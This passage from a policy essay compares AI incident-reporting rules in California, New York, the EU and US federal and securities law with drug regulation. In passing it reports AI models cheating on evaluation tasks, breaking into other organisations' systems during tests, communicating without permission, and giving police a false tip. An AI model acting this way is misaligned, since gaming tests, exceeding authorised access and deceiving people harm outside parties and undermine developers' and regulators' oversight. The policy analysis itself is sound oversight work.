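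The mass-harm category leaves a different gap. Suppose a model gives a user expert help in making a poison, and the user kills three people. Three deaths are too few to count as mass harm. The developer could also say that it never lost control of the model, because the model did what the user asked. So the developer would have no clear duty to report the deaths, whereas a drug company has to report even one death. If 51 people died, the developer would have to file a report, but by then the state would surely have heard about the deaths from hospitals and the police.

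A low threshold has drawbacks too. The FDA received 640,000 reports of drug side effects in 2013, and a state emergency office has far fewer staff than the FDA. Models also misbehave often. Arnold and Llerena cite an earlier METR finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every such attempt had to be reported, the few serious cases would be hard to find.

Drug law deals with this partly by exempting harms already on the label from expedited reporting. Arnold and Llerena propose something similar for AI. Developers would report events that are surprising, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, or that expose a security failure. Once regulators understood a type of event well, they could take it off the list. An agency would need the power to adjust the rules. New York has given its new office rulemaking authority, according to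 *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), though the office presumably can't rewrite the four categories in the act.

A federal bill called FRONTIER would drop the harm requirement from most incident categories. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, unauthorised access to a model's weights, deception of the developer and loss of control would each be reportable even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified as a loss of control.

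### OpenAI asks for a wider law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potentially serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had declined to support SB 53 until Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

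This definition would cover the Hugging Face breach and probably all the break-ins during Irregular's tests. It would not cover the warning sign in May, when an OpenAI team noticed models communicating without permission, because no other organisation was involved. It also would not cover the false tip that an Anthropic model gave to the Philadelphia police, because that didn't require breaching anyone's security.

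Critics questioned OpenAI's motives. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, quotes Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura thought the cost of monitoring could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but also that the safeguards might be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI had told Newsom that young companies often can't afford to comply. Exempting developers below the $500 million revenue threshold would answer much of this objection, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

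The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and the law doesn't seem to have changed since. On 10 November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still listed better reporting of serious incidents as something California needed to work on.

### Europe's exemption for research

The European AI Office has gone further than California. In October, Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, said the office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had found the companies' voluntarily published documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*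 (2026).

One of the companies' possible defences is that the AI Act does not cover these incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about this. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". But one of the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face was already on sale, and so were some of the Anthropic models involved in the break-ins. The exemption might therefore cover only one of the two OpenAI models.

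Drug law does the opposite. A company has less time to report a death that its drug may have caused in a trial than one that may have been caused by a drug on sale. Regulators want to hear sooner about products in testing because they know less about them. An AI model in testing may likewise be more capable than any on sale, and researchers may have switched off its safeguards, as OpenAI had before the Hugging Face breach.

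The companies can also argue about what counts as a serious incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that lawmakers wrote the act's definition for AI systems with a specific purpose and didn't adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. The definition includes death, serious harm to health and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code is clearer because it sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

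The AI Office could enforce these rules only from August 2026, and most of the known break-ins happened before that. The developers had agreed to follow the code since August 2025, so they can't say the duty was new, but they can question whether the office may punish them for conduct before it could enforce the rules.

### Auditors by the end of December

The US federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House said that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). All six except OpenAI are listed on a stock market.

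An auditor with access to a company's logs could find incidents that the company missed or chose not to report. But minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. Companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors should check. Irregular's conduct in August also shows that a firm paid by AI developers may wait for its customers to speak first.

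Lawmakers in California and New York considered mandatory outside checks and dropped them, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois kept them and, from 2028, will require large developers to have a yearly independent audit and to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, also prohibited auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and banned payments that depended on the audit's result. The Illinois audits test whether a developer follows its own safety framework, so they won't necessarily uncover unreported incidents.

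### Listing tests before the results are known

Drug companies have to register most later-phase trials before anyone knows the results. No AI law has an equivalent. The closest is a requirement in all three states that large developers send the state a summary, usually every three months, of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise.

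A register of AI tests could list whole test programmes. An entry might say that a developer will test a certain model for hacking ability, with 500 attempts at each task, and finish by 30 June. The results would be due 90 days later, whether or not the model was on sale. Readers could spot light testing by comparing entries, for example if one developer planned 500 attempts and another only 10. The fixed deadline would also stop developers from postponing bad results by postponing a release.

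The obvious objection to making AI developers report the result of every test is that they would test less to avoid bad results. Drug companies can't skip their trials, because the FDA won't approve a drug without them. Arnold and Llerena make the same point about risk assessments, and conclude that a reporting duty has to come with minimum requirements for what companies assess. The EU's code partly does this by requiring outside evaluation of most new frontier models. It also recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before its release.

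Developers would also object that a register would show competitors what they are working on. Drug companies had the same worry, and some seem to have developed drugs more slowly once they had to post results. A regulator could keep entries confidential for some months before publishing them. Competitors would then learn less, but outsiders would still eventually find out which tests had no published result.

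The burden of registration is harder to judge. Anthropic's search in July covered 141,006 test runs, so registering each run would be impractical, but there are presumably far fewer test programmes.

### Starting the clock at first notice

Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) contrasts California, where the duty to report begins only when an incident has definitely happened, with New York, where a reasonable belief that one has happened is enough. New York's rule gives companies less opportunity to delay a report with a long internal investigation. US medical device law is stricter still, because a manufacturer counts as aware of a harm as soon as any employee is.

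If Google's break-ins had been reportable, the company would have had to report them to New York by 3 August and to California by 15 August. It confirmed them only on 18 September. The other three developers told the public within California's 15 days anyway, but none did so within New York's 72 hours.

A shorter reporting deadline would not fix slow detection, which caused most of the delay in all four cases. It could make detection worse, since a developer that doesn't search its logs never forms the reasonable belief that starts the deadline. OpenAI's proposal to make developers monitor their models addresses slow detection more directly.

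Companies often say that early reports will be wrong. Drug companies must send what they know within 15 days and follow up later. The EU's code similarly requires developers to follow up their first report with updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and to send a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days of resolving it. California lets developers amend their reports but doesn't require them to.

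The state reporting forms have a more basic flaw. They record the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model, but not when the company first noticed it. Without that date, even the regulator can't calculate the disclosure lag from a form, and nobody could repeat for AI the study that found one in ten drug reports were late. Adding the date to the form would take almost no effort.

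### Publishing the regulator's copy

All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California's first summary of incidents is due in 2027, and if the state keeps its current interpretation of the reporting threshold, the summary may leave out every break-in of 2026. Anonymising the summaries will also be difficult, because so few companies train frontier models that a description detailed enough to be useful will often identify the developer.

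Secrecy may make a developer more candid with a regulator, because its competitors and shareholders can't read the report. It could also keep attackers from learning the details of a flaw in encryption. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that companies aren't harmed by looking hard for problems. They also want governments to be able to warn the public and companies at risk.

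When the FDA publishes its rejection letters, it blacks out trade secrets but leaves the company's name and most of the safety problems. A state could make a similar compromise with AI incident reports by publishing the developer's name, the dates and the type of incident, and withholding the technical details for as long as they remained dangerous. The state's law should itself require publication. The FDA relied on doubtful legal authority to publish its letters, and it paused publication at least twice in 2026.

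The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) links to a portal where members of the public can report incidents too. Hugging Face and the researchers who found OpenAI's agents on other people's websites could have used it. Such reports would give the state a second record, much as a hospital's report lets the FDA check a device maker's dates. But the state is required to review only the developers' reports and can ignore the public's.

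### Fines that regulators use

By January 2022 the FDA hadn't collected any fines for missing trial results, though a deadline alone got many companies to post them. A state might therefore get some benefit from its AI law without fining anyone. But anyone can check a public registry for missing trial results, and there is no similar way to tell that an incident report is missing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

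An employee is probably the state's best chance of learning about an unreported incident. SB 53 protects California staff who tell the attorney general that their employer has broken the law. This protection doesn't help much if the incident fell below the threshold, because then the employer hasn't broken the reporting rule.

Bigger fines would encourage companies to report the problems they find, but would also discourage them from looking. A regulator could reduce this effect by punishing late reports and neglected monitoring, but never the incident itself, and by being more lenient with companies that find their own mistakes. At present, these companies are treated more harshly. Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting remains voluntary, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. Anthropic, for example, received a letter from Congress after sharing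 information.

### Reporting through the SEC

The SEC could add AI incidents to the events that listed companies must report on Form 8-K, as it did with cyber incidents in 2023. If it copied that rule exactly, a company would have four business days to report an incident, starting only when it decided that the incident was material. The rule would have produced few reports, if any, in the summer of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI weren't listed, and Meta and Google could easily have decided that brief intrusions during a test were immaterial to companies of their size.

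The rule for mines is a better model, because it covers certain safety orders whether or not they matter to investors. A similar rule for AI could cover any unauthorised access to another organisation's computers. Under such a rule, Google would have had to disclose its break-ins by 6 August, six weeks before it did, and the disclosure would have been public, unlike a report to California.

The SEC could copy the cyber rule's provision for secrecy, which lets a company delay its announcement if the US attorney general decides that announcing would seriously endanger national security or public safety. Someone outside the company then decides whether a delay is justified, which wasn't clearly the case when Anthropic and OpenAI chose what to say about the encryption flaws.

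But an SEC rule of this kind would apply only to listed companies. OpenAI could avoid it by staying unlisted, and other developers would have a reason to do the same. Chakravorti's proposed Public Risk Statement would have the same limit if it were only an addition to a prospectus. Under an SEC rule, investors might also receive many notices about incidents that don't affect their shares, at a time when the SEC is trying to reduce how much companies have to file.

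State law and securities law also cover different losses. In both California and New York, a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count towards the $1 billion damage threshold. If an AI incident cut its developer's market value by $30 billion without injuring anyone or damaging any property, it would almost certainly be material to investors, but the developer might have nothing to report to the state.
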